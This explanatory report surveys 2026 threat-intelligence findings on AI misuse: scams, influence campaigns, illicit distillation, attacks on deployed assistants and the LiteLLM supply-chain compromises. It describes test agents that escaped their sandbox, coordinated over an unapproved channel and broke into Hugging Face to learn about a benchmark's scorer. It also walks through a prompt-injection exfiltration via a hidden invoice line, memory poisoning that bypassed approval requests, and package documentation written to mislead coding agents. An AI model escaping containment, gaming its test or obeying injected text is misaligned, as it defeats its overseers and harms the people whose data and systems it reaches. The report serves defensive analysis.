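One network, probably based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted men who clicked on the ads, and human workers then used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers kept a daily report on how much they hoped to take from each victim in the final payment, which they called the "kill". Their notes suggest they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

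Anthropic found a group of fraudulent dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. These personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and paid workers handled the video calls that Claude could not make. The operator's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, so the fraud was not visible in any single conversation.

In influence campaigns, how a message is distributed seems to matter more than who or what wrote it. OpenAI describes a Russia-linked operation in which some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The difference seemed to depend mainly on how popular the posting accounts were.

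In October 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian campaign in which operators tricked Peruvian schools. It was the first campaign OpenAI had placed in the second-highest category for impact, according to CNA, and it reached that level largely through conventional deception. A Polish news report on one of the school events led a member of the European Parliament to comment, KJZZ reports, and AI-generated material made up only a minority of the operators' work. In an Iranian campaign uncovered at the same time, operators posing as seven invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles with real outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches, but editors at those outlets had to accept them.

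### Copied models and resold access

Some of the heaviest misuse is illicit distillation, which involves no hacking of a victim. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone does it covertly and on an industrial scale to another company's model, usually through fake accounts.

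In February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attempt to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary, using more than 100,000 prompts. The full reasoning is valuable for training a new model, which can learn from the steps as well as the answer. Google says it detected the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

Anthropic's figures from later in the year are far larger. It accuses seven Chinese companies and gives exchange totals for five of them. An exchange is one request and Claude's response. Each daily average below is the total divided by the number of days. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are correct only if the count covers all three months.

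| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

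The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ. For example, Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. Google's February figure counts a single campaign, so it does not show that Gemini was distilled less than Claude.

All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. In the week of Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and the FBI also accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the developers, though, so their statement may not be independent confirmation.

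Anthropic's findings suggest that distillation can expose customers' data, although the Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February that it was mainly a risk to model developers and did not usually threaten ordinary users. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. One engineer who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Anthropic also says that Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude, including some that came through routing services popular in the US and Europe. Customers may therefore have sent confidential material to a company with which they had no agreement.

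Much of this traffic reached Claude through proxy services, which buy, create or steal large numbers of accounts and sell access to them. Hackers use similar arrangements. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a China-linked group that had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia was using software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Other tools register new accounts automatically and exploit free trials. If a developer bans one account, the pooling software switches to another.

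Some services also mislead their buyers. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to run its own model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but gave customers answers from a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

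Stolen keys are especially useful to attackers because the owner pays the bill and the activity appears under the owner's name. They also make developers' statistics harder to interpret, because one banned account may represent a single criminal, dozens of customers of a reseller or a legitimate company whose key was stolen.

### How much do attackers gain?

Developers use the word "uplift" for the extra speed, scale or depth that an attacker gains from AI, and their conclusions about it seem to conflict. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and gain no new offensive capability. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case, according to WPTV. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described a move towards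 industrial-scale use of AI. By September, Anthropic was claiming that AI had "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals.

Part of the conflict comes from different definitions. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers anything they could not have found in public sources, while Anthropic asks how much more an attacker can do with the same people. Suppose two hackers use AI to send a well-known kind of phishing email to fifty ministries, a job that once took ten people. They have gained a great deal by Anthropic's test but nothing new by OpenAI's. Anthropic also says that none of its September cases depended on an entirely novel technique, which is close to what OpenAI had said eleven months earlier.

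Developers' reports also differ partly because they were written at different times. In February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no breakthrough by state-backed groups that fundamentally changed the threat. Three months later, it reported the first previously unknown flaw that it believed criminals had exploited with AI's help. It also saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attack code. Google's analysts had much the same kinds of evidence both times, so their tone most likely changed because attackers' behaviour did.

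Anthropic's data for 2025 also resemble OpenAI's. In the first half of the 832-account study, which ended around September 2025, two-thirds of the accounts were low-risk, and malware development and disguise were already among the most common uses. OpenAI's October cases consisted largely of the same work. But the two developers were seeing different attackers at about the same time, so timing does not fully explain the differences in their findings. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, weeks before OpenAI published its conclusion.

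The product attackers used may be one reason. About 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study misused Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them, so Anthropic could see more of the attackers' work. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT for code and ran his tools elsewhere. But Guru and colleagues found no meaningful difference in risk between people who used Claude Code and those who used only the chat window or a direct connection to the model. The product may therefore have more effect on what investigators can see than on how dangerous the user is.

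Case selection probably matters most. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Most involved AI working inside victims' systems, so they resemble the 6.5% of accounts that used Claude for lateral movement much more than the rest. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers scams, influence campaigns and suspicious approaches to US officials, but no malware or break-ins, so it cannot show whether hackers using OpenAI's models had started to behave like those using Anthropic's.

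The best evidence for Anthropic's claim is the case of a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. Working alone with Claude and stolen keys, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Claude helped exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the attacker used the flaw successfully on at least four sites. In another case, a group that included two Chinese undergraduates had AI agents search network equipment for flaws and collected more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

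These results are remarkable for such small teams, but "collapsed" overstates the evidence. Anthropic compares the teams with its own estimate of how many skilled people such campaigns would have needed a year earlier, not with what the same attackers could have done without AI. Not all of the attackers were beginners, since one of the students had interned at a security company. GTG-20006 also did things the hacktivist did not, such as breaking into hotel Wi-Fi companies to reach particular Ukrainian officials. A state may keep an advantage in knowing whom to target and what to do with the information.

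Together, the reports indicate that during 2026 AI greatly reduced the labour some attackers needed for familiar kinds of attack and helped a few of them find new flaws, but nobody has shown how common those attackers are.

### What an ordinary company can infer

A machine-parts maker with sixty employees cannot use these reports to calculate its chance of facing an AI-assisted attack, because developers do not know how many companies attackers have tried to break into with their models, or how many attacks used other models. The rise from 33% to 56% in Anthropic's study describes how dangerous the banned accounts were, not how many companies they attacked, so it does not show that the firm's risk rose by the same proportion.

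The managers can learn more from the attackers' methods. Anthropic lists stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing, all of which were common before AI. If the firm has a remote-access device that nobody has updated, it has the kind of weakness these attackers exploit. AI mainly shortens the time available to respond. Some of the breaches in Anthropic's report, including one by suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group, took two to three hours. An alert that arrives at midnight may therefore be of little use if nobody reads it until morning.

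Being small may also protect the firm less than it used to. Anthropic argues that when attacks cost less, criminals can profit from victims who were once not worth attacking. This is an economic prediction that the cases Anthropic selected cannot prove. The firm has a more direct reason for concern if it supplies parts to a drone manufacturer, because GTG-20006 stole the mailboxes of such suppliers.

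Even if the firm has no designs worth stealing, a thief could resell its access keys for AI models or use them to attack someone else. The first sign of the theft might be an unexpectedly large bill. A clean antivirus scan is also slightly less reassuring than before, because at least one group has AI agents that rebuild its malware whenever a security product detects it.

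## What do the reports find about attacks on AI systems in use?

A company that runs its own AI assistant gives attackers a new target, whether or not they use AI themselves. Microsoft has unusually broad records of such attacks because many organisations run their AI systems on Azure, its cloud service. It publishes findings from them in its yearly *Digital Defense Report*, and the 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026.

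### What attackers tried on Azure

Four techniques made up roughly 90% of the attack activity that Microsoft saw against AI systems on Azure. *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026*, a Microsoft employee's summary for security chiefs, gives the breakdown (Microsoft, 2026). The examples in the table show each technique used against the assistant that checks a finance department's invoices.

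| Technique | Share of activity | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious link injection | 52% | A hidden line in an invoice makes the assistant write a link that carries data to the attacker |
| Jailbreaks | 16% | A user talks the model into a request that its safeguards should refuse |
| Tool and agent abuse | 12% | An attacker gets the assistant to open messages that have nothing to do with invoices |
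| Identity and credential abuse | 10% | A thief steals the assistant's access key and logs in with it |

In the largest category, attackers inject malicious links and data flows out, according to IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen*, a German trade magazine's article on the report. An attack of this kind typically works as follows:

1. The attacker sends an invoice that contains a hidden line of text.
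2. An employee asks the assistant an innocent question, and the assistant reads the invoice to answer it.
3. The hidden line tells the model to add a link to its answer, with some of the mailbox's contents in the link's address.
4. The employee clicks the link, or the chat window automatically fetches a picture from that address. Either way, the attacker's server receives the address and the data in it.

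Limiting the assistant to drafting emails would not stop this theft, because the assistant never sends an email during the attack. Restricting the chat window to opening links and pictures from approved websites would help more.

Links can also carry instructions into an assistant. In a February post on AI recommendation poisoning, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that contain a hidden instruction for the reader's assistant to store in its memory. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends the supplier named in the instruction, and the company commits millions to a contract. Microsoft also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, so some of these tricks may have stopped working.

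The 52% is the share of activity that involved links, and it does not measure damage. A single login with a stolen key may count as one attempt yet do far more harm than a thousand emails containing the same link, which may count as a thousand. Microsoft can also count only the attacks it recognises on Azure, so its figures exclude attacks on assistants that run on employees' laptops or in other companies' clouds. It sells both the cloud service and the tools to protect it, so it has a reason to publicise the threat, although that alone does not make the breakdown wrong.

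The Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that frontier models, the most capable ones, "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", unlike some of the software around them. Link injection is consistent with this finding because the attacker does not have to break into the model. The model follows an instruction in the text it was given, and the surrounding software lets the data out.

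Jailbreaks are harder to reconcile with Google's finding, because a successful jailbreak defeats the model's own safeguards. Google's own analysts list attackers who got past such safeguards by giving a model an invented role. The analysts seem to reserve the term "direct compromise" for a kind of breakthrough they had not yet seen. Google builds frontier models, so it benefits from the finding, but the attacks on AI systems that its analysts describe did enter through malicious packages and skills.

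### Browser extensions that copied conversations

Attackers can use browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, to steal what employees tell an AI model. An extension with permission to read web pages can also read a conversation with ChatGPT, so attackers don't need access to the model or the company's servers.

In December 2025, the security company OX Security reported two such extensions for Google's Chrome browser, according to CyberInsider. Both posed as AI assistants and asked users for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics". But they took entire conversations, the addresses of all open tabs, and session tokens, which can let a thief into an account without the password.

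Press accounts give either 600,000 or 900,000 installs, almost certainly for the same campaign. CyberInsider lists 600,000 installs for one extension and 300,000 for the other. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) also gives 600,000 for the larger extension, and more than 900,000 for the campaign. When Microsoft investigated the extensions, it used a figure of about 900,000 from others' reporting.

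The lower figure comes from Microsoft's yearly report. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*, it refers to one extension, found in December 2025, with more than 600,000 installs. This matches the larger of the two extensions behind the 900,000 figure, so adding 600,000 to 900,000 probably counts one extension twice.

The counts of affected organisations also differ, with almost 10,000 for the single extension and more than 20,000 "enterprise tenants" for the campaign. A tenant is a customer's separate area in Microsoft's cloud, and one company can have several, so the two numbers are hard to compare. The tenant count is the stronger evidence of harm to businesses, because Microsoft took it from its own telemetry.

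The larger extension carried Google's "Featured" badge, which signals that an extension follows good practice. Both extensions were still in the Chrome store the day after OX Security reported them, but were gone by late January 2026. Removing them did not recover the stolen conversations, which Microsoft says often contain code, system designs and passwords. A company that finds either extension on a laptop should also replace any passwords the employee pasted into a chat.

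Microsoft's finding on AI browsers, which have a built-in assistant, is less conclusive. More than 40% of the organisations in its data use these browsers daily. In May 2026, Microsoft linked them to incidents involving 57 families of malware, with the browser as the first point of infection. That figure is the number of malware types, not incidents, and the finding does not show that the assistant caused the infections, since people also get malware through ordinary browsers.

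### What a compromised agent passes on

An attacker who compromises an AI agent can take actions as well as get the information that a stolen conversation would provide. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, Microsoft warns that whoever compromises an agent inherits the trust of other services, which carry out the agent's requests without asking a person. The attacker may also reach the control plane, the system that administrators use to create servers and change permissions.

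Suppose the invoice assistant runs under the finance director's account. An attacker who takes control of the assistant can open everything the director can, including payroll files and board papers. If the assistant has its own account, with access to one folder of invoices, the same attack exposes only that folder. Microsoft therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named employee responsible for it.

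This weakness is older than AI. Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack systems to test them, attributes most of its success to "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". Help Net Security reports that in 52.2% of the intrusions in Microsoft's data that began with a valid account, the intruders went on to look for more credentials. An agent that stores keys for several services saves them some of that searching.

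Some attackers only want computing power. In one case described by CrowdStrike, a security software company, intruders gained administrator access to a cloud account and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models within two minutes, at the victim's expense (Help Net Security, *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths*, 2026). A spending limit could cut such a theft short, long before a monthly bill revealed it. In other attacks, criminals exploited flaws in AI server software to steal configuration data and install programs that mine cryptocurrency.

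Some attackers steal the contents of AI systems. In the second quarter of 2026, extortion gangs took models, prompts, agent skills and source code from companies in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The victims included healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies as well as technology firms. Google's analysts also saw a Chinese espionage group target AI research at universities and at medical and military institutions in North America. A company that does not develop models may still be at risk, since its prompts can reveal internal rules and the names of the systems its agents use.

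### Commands that look like an employee's

Attackers who already have access to a computer can use its AI applications to do their work. Elastic, which sells software for detecting attacks, found two examples among the intrusions it studied between April and September 2026. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes both.

An attacker who had connected remotely to a Windows computer used Claude Code through an extension in the victim's code editor. The attacker prepared tools with it and reached an outside server through a hidden connection. On a Mac, commands run through the ChatGPT desktop application read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then opened the user's saved passwords. The attacker already had access in both cases, and neither showed a flaw in the application or a break-in at Anthropic or OpenAI.

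Malware can use the same method automatically. The s1ngularity malware, which spread through malicious code packages in August 2025, searched infected machines for Claude Code and similar tools from Google and Amazon. It ran these tools with loosened permissions to look for passwords and keys, and leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. IT-Administrator reports that Microsoft calls this "Living off the AI", a play on "living off the land", the older practice of attacking a computer with the tools already on it.

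CrowdStrike separately counted more than 90 organisations where attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools, according to Digitalisation World's *AI arms race*. Some of these organisations may also be among the 225 victims, so adding the two figures could overstate the total.

These attacks are hard to spot because the company has approved the software and expects it to run commands. Mike Nichols, who manages Elastic's security business, said that when an attacker is behind an agent, "its activity looks exactly like the employee who installed it". A security team that raises an alert whenever an AI application does something unusual might receive more alerts than it can read, but a team that trusts every approved application will miss the attacker. DQ Channels presents this as the central choice in Elastic's findings.

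False alerts can accumulate quickly. In a hypothetical company where 200 programmers each use an agent that runs 300 commands a day, there are 60,000 commands to check daily. A rule that wrongly flags one in 500 would produce 120 false alerts a day, and one real attack a month would be easy to overlook among them.

The Mac case suggests that a narrower rule can work. An assistant has many good reasons to read an internal document but few to open a user's saved passwords, so an alert for opening saved passwords would probably have caught the attack without many false alarms.

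The Windows case is harder, because programmers prepare tools and connect to outside servers all the time. The remote login that came first might be the better clue. Elastic recommends listing the approved AI applications, learning how people normally use them, and combining records from computers, cloud services and user accounts. Elastic sells software for that kind of analysis, but the two cases support its advice, since checking whether either application was approved would not have revealed the attacker.

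Companies have faced this problem before with remote-support software, which attackers abused in 23 of Elastic's cases. The two AI cases show that attackers have used the newer method against real victims, but they are too few to show how common it is.

### What testers have achieved

Other attacks on AI systems have worked mainly in tests. Many agents keep notes between conversations, and Microsoft's red team found that an attacker who can place text where an agent will read it can often get that text saved in the notes. One malicious email could therefore keep influencing an agent long after the employee who received it has deleted it. Email was the main route the red team observed for this attack, which is called memory poisoning.

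The testers also defeated a common safeguard, the rule that a person must approve risky actions. Some approval requests were ignored, and in other tests a false policy in the agent's poisoned memory bypassed the request. IT-Administrator reports that Microsoft therefore wants a fixed rule, not the model, to determine when an agent must ask for approval. The advice is sensible even if criminals have yet to copy the attack, because an instruction that can mislead a model about invoices can also mislead it about whether it needs permission.

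A test can show that an attack is possible, but its conditions may be easier than those in a real company. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack without human help and took control of an entire simulated company network, but nobody was defending it. Microsoft cites research from June 2026 showing that a self-spreading, AI-driven worm is feasible with current technology. It warns that such a worm could soon use stolen AI keys to improve itself, but does not claim to have found one in use.

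Microsoft has seen only low volumes of AI-orchestrated attacks in real intrusions, and people still direct most complex attacks. A security chief can use the red team's results to decide what to test on the company's own agents. The Azure figures and Elastic's cases are better guides to what to look for in the logs now.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and they escaped from their isolated test environment.

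The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Two outside organisations also investigated: METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. OpenAI and both organisations published reports on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

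METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's own records are unlikely to have revealed this coordination, because the messages did not pass through its systems. METR presumably needed OpenAI's records for its counts, which makes its evidence less independent than its analysis.

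METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the program that scored a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. The usual explanation, which Help Net Security gives in its account of Microsoft's yearly report, is that they wanted the test's answer keys. METR's explanation deserves more weight because its investigators examined the agents' reasoning, although the reasons a model writes down may not fully explain its behaviour. In both explanations, the agents' aim concerned the test, not money or espionage.

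Elastic's analysts looked for traces of automation in the attack. DQ Channels reports that they found commands repeated seconds apart and an exploit followed by a basic coding error. Such traces may help a defender recognise that software is choosing the commands, but they cannot show whether a criminal started the software or a developer lost control of it. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents.

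The lack of a human attacker probably made little difference to Hugging Face's security staff, who had to remove the intruders either way. It matters more when a company plans its defences, because security teams usually ask who would profit from attacking them. They would not have identified an agent looking for information about its own test by asking that.

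## What do the reports find about the AI supply chain?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test environment through a server that OpenAI had set up so they could download the software packages they needed. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, Vuksan (2026) traces the escape to a previously unknown flaw in that server. He argues that nearly all of the year's AI agent incidents came through the software supply chain. Vuksan is an executive at ReversingLabs, which sells tools for inspecting software files, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

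The AI supply chain consists of the models, datasets, code packages, tools, skills and hosted services that an AI system depends on. Researchers have found malicious examples of nearly all of these. The evidence of theft is strongest for code packages, because investigators can often trace stolen keys from one victim to the next.

### How TeamPCP reached LiteLLM

Software projects usually publish new versions through an automated build system, which stores the token needed to upload releases to a registry such as PyPI. A malicious tool running inside the build system can copy that token. The thief can then publish a release of the project containing malicious code that steals more tokens from whoever installs it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that this cycle continues as long as it yields new credentials.

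The criminal group TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, went through the cycle several times in March 2026:

1. In late February, someone exploited a badly configured task in the GitHub project of Trivy, a free scanner for software flaws, and stole an access token. Integrity360, a security services company, attributes the theft to an autonomous AI bot called "hackerbot-claw".
2. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, disclosed the problem on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days. Aqua later acknowledged that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).
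3. On 19 March, TeamPCP published a malicious release of Trivy. It also tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in other projects' build systems, according to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.
4. The group then released a worm on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 23 March it compromised tools made by Checkmarx, another security company.
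5. On 24 March, it published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.
6. On 27 March, it did the same to Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, as Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) records.

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their software but had not fixed which version to run, so their build system fetched the malicious release, which stole the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Endor Labs researcher Kiran Raj points out that scanners make good targets because they run where projects keep valuable credentials.

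### What the group stole, and who used it

The malware in LiteLLM searched the places where developers usually leave passwords and keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* lists its targets as logins for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, database credentials, private encryption keys, cryptocurrency wallets and records of typed commands. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a backdoor that fetched new instructions every 50 minutes, according to Techzine's Dutch-language article *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval*.

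Version 1.82.8 was the more dangerous of the two. It added a file that runs every time Python starts, so the malware could run even if nobody had used LiteLLM since installing it.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, reported the malware after it severely disrupted his own computer. PyPI received 13 reports from users and blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure of about 40 minutes, while the timeline in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* implies about three hours. PyPI runs the registry, so its figure is probably the best. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice, telling anyone who had installed the package during a period of more than five hours to check their systems.

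The malicious versions of LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads. The package normally has around 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in the time the malware was available. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Many of the downloads probably came from automated builds, so they far outnumber the people affected.

According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP made money from the stolen cloud keys and GitHub tokens by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. A company that installed LiteLLM in March might therefore have faced an attack by one of those groups weeks later. FBI official Brett Leatherman warned at the time that more break-ins and extortion attempts would follow.

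Later estimates of the damage measure different things. The security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March LiteLLM attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A company's domain could appear there because a supplier had stored one of its passwords, so the attackers did not necessarily enter 2,488 networks. Australian police estimate that the attackers hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials across the whole campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026).

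On 26 August, the police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being principal participants. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) quotes the police describing a "highly organised syndicate". Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, thinks the group was not especially sophisticated, but was dangerous because it quickly used exploits and malware that other people had published. The March attacks fit his account well, since they depended on stolen tokens and on Aqua's slow replacement of its credentials.

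### Why a gateway is a valuable target

LiteLLM is a gateway that can connect to more than a hundred model providers, and it needs a working key for each one a company uses. An attacker who compromises the gateway may therefore find all of these keys, rather than the single key they might find in an ordinary program. Techzine reports that Hunt.io counted more than 33,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet in March.

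Google's analysts warned that victims of the March attack could lose many AI keys, but the thefts they described in detail involved cloud keys and GitHub tokens. Another malicious version of LiteLLM, published on 21 October 2026, targeted AI credentials more clearly. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), it searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor and tried to read the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database.

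Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud keys could access. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* connects this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on their victims' accounts. It links only the March attack to TeamPCP.

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. It signed its releases, and only an account tied to one laptop in its office could publish them, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The October attacker got past these safeguards with a key that LiteLLM already knew it had exposed:

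1. On 27 May, a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service went into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but did not cancel the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the service and extract an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.
3. With the owner's access, the attacker stole similar tokens from two engineers.
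4. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its rules so that any two engineers could release a new version. The attacker used one token to start the release and another to approve it.
5. The build system took its code from a lookalike project whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen.

LiteLLM's own system then "built, signed and published" the malware, as LiteLLM (2026) puts it.

The first public explanation, reported by Help Net Security on 22 October, was different. LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw and taken the tokens from log files. LiteLLM published its full analysis the next day and has since said that some of its early beliefs were inaccurate or incomplete. A company that read only the first account might have checked its gateway for the wrong weakness.

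The table compares the two attacks. A Docker image is a ready-made copy of a program for running on a server.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| How the attacker published | With a stolen PyPI token | Through LiteLLM's own build system |
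| Official public Docker image | Safe | Malicious for about two and a half hours |

A company that ran the official Docker image was safe in March but could have installed malware from the same source in October. Checking the signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's system had signed the malicious release. A short delay before installing new releases would have avoided the malware both times. PyPI suggests setting installation software to ignore any release less than three days old, and each malicious version was gone from PyPI within three hours. But attackers exploited an earlier flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure, so a company that waits three days for every release may install an urgent fix too late. PyPI therefore advises developers to let security updates through sooner.

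### Malware that uses the victim's AI tools

In August 2025, seven months before the first LiteLLM attack, the s1ngularity malware made its victims' AI tools search for secrets. It spread through eight malicious versions of Nx, a program developers use to build and test software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* describes how the attackers collected what the tools found.

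A script in the package created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallet data there, so the attackers needed no server of their own. Anyone, including the attackers, could find the data by searching GitHub for repositories whose names began with "s1ngularity-repository".

The malicious versions were available for 5 hours and 20 minutes. StepSecurity, a security company that analysed the attack, warned that thousands of developers may have been exposed in that time. In a second wave two days later, attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make organisations' private repositories public.

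It is unclear how much the AI tools helped the thieves. Ordinary malware needs a list of places to look, while an AI tool can follow a general description of what to find. But a model may refuse the request or overlook a file, and TeamPCP's malware stole a great deal from LiteLLM users with an ordinary search. A more reliable advantage may be that security software treats it as normal for a coding tool to open many files.

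Eriksen has seen no indication that TeamPCP was behind s1ngularity or Shai-Hulud, a worm that infected more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. Press reports have often attributed Shai-Hulud to the group, which copied the worm later. In May 2026, researchers at Aikido found a version called Mini Shai-Hulud in more than 170 npm packages and in the official Python package of Mistral AI, a French model developer, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack.

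Attackers have also tried to get AI tools to install malware. In April 2026, ReversingLabs published research on PromptMink, a campaign it attributes to a North Korean group. Vuksan reports that the attackers wrote their packages' documentation to be more convincing to an AI coding assistant than to a human programmer. In one case, a coding agent based on Claude Opus added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project. Fake packages traditionally depend on a programmer mistyping a name or failing to look closely. An agent that chooses its own packages reads the documentation carefully, so attackers can also use the documentation to mislead it.

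### Agent skills

An attacker needs less persuasion with a malicious agent skill, because agents are designed to follow a skill's instructions. Suppose an employee at the company with forty OpenClaw laptops installs a skill for converting PDF files. The skill's instructions begin with a setup command that downloads a password-stealing program. The agent already has permission to run commands. The PDF converter works, so the employee has no reason to suspect anything.

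Researchers at VirusTotal reported on malicious OpenClaw skills in early February 2026. Acronis later identified more than 575, which posed as useful tools. According to Help Net Security, the skills installed password stealers, cryptocurrency miners and other malware on Windows and macOS computers. Google's analysts describe this method as opportunistic but easy enough to appeal to many kinds of attacker.

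ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, responded by sending every published skill to VirusTotal. A service called Code Insight analyses what each skill does and checks its text for unsafe instructions. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it.

*Technical Report* (2026) offers a better basis than Acronis's count for estimating how common malicious skills are, since it covers 3,984 skills from major marketplaces. The researchers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, equivalent to about 1.9% of the skills. They also found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of skills, but carelessness can cause such problems too, for example if a legitimate skill handles passwords badly and exposes them to another program. At least eight confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub when the study came out, which suggests that the marketplace's checks had not caught everything.

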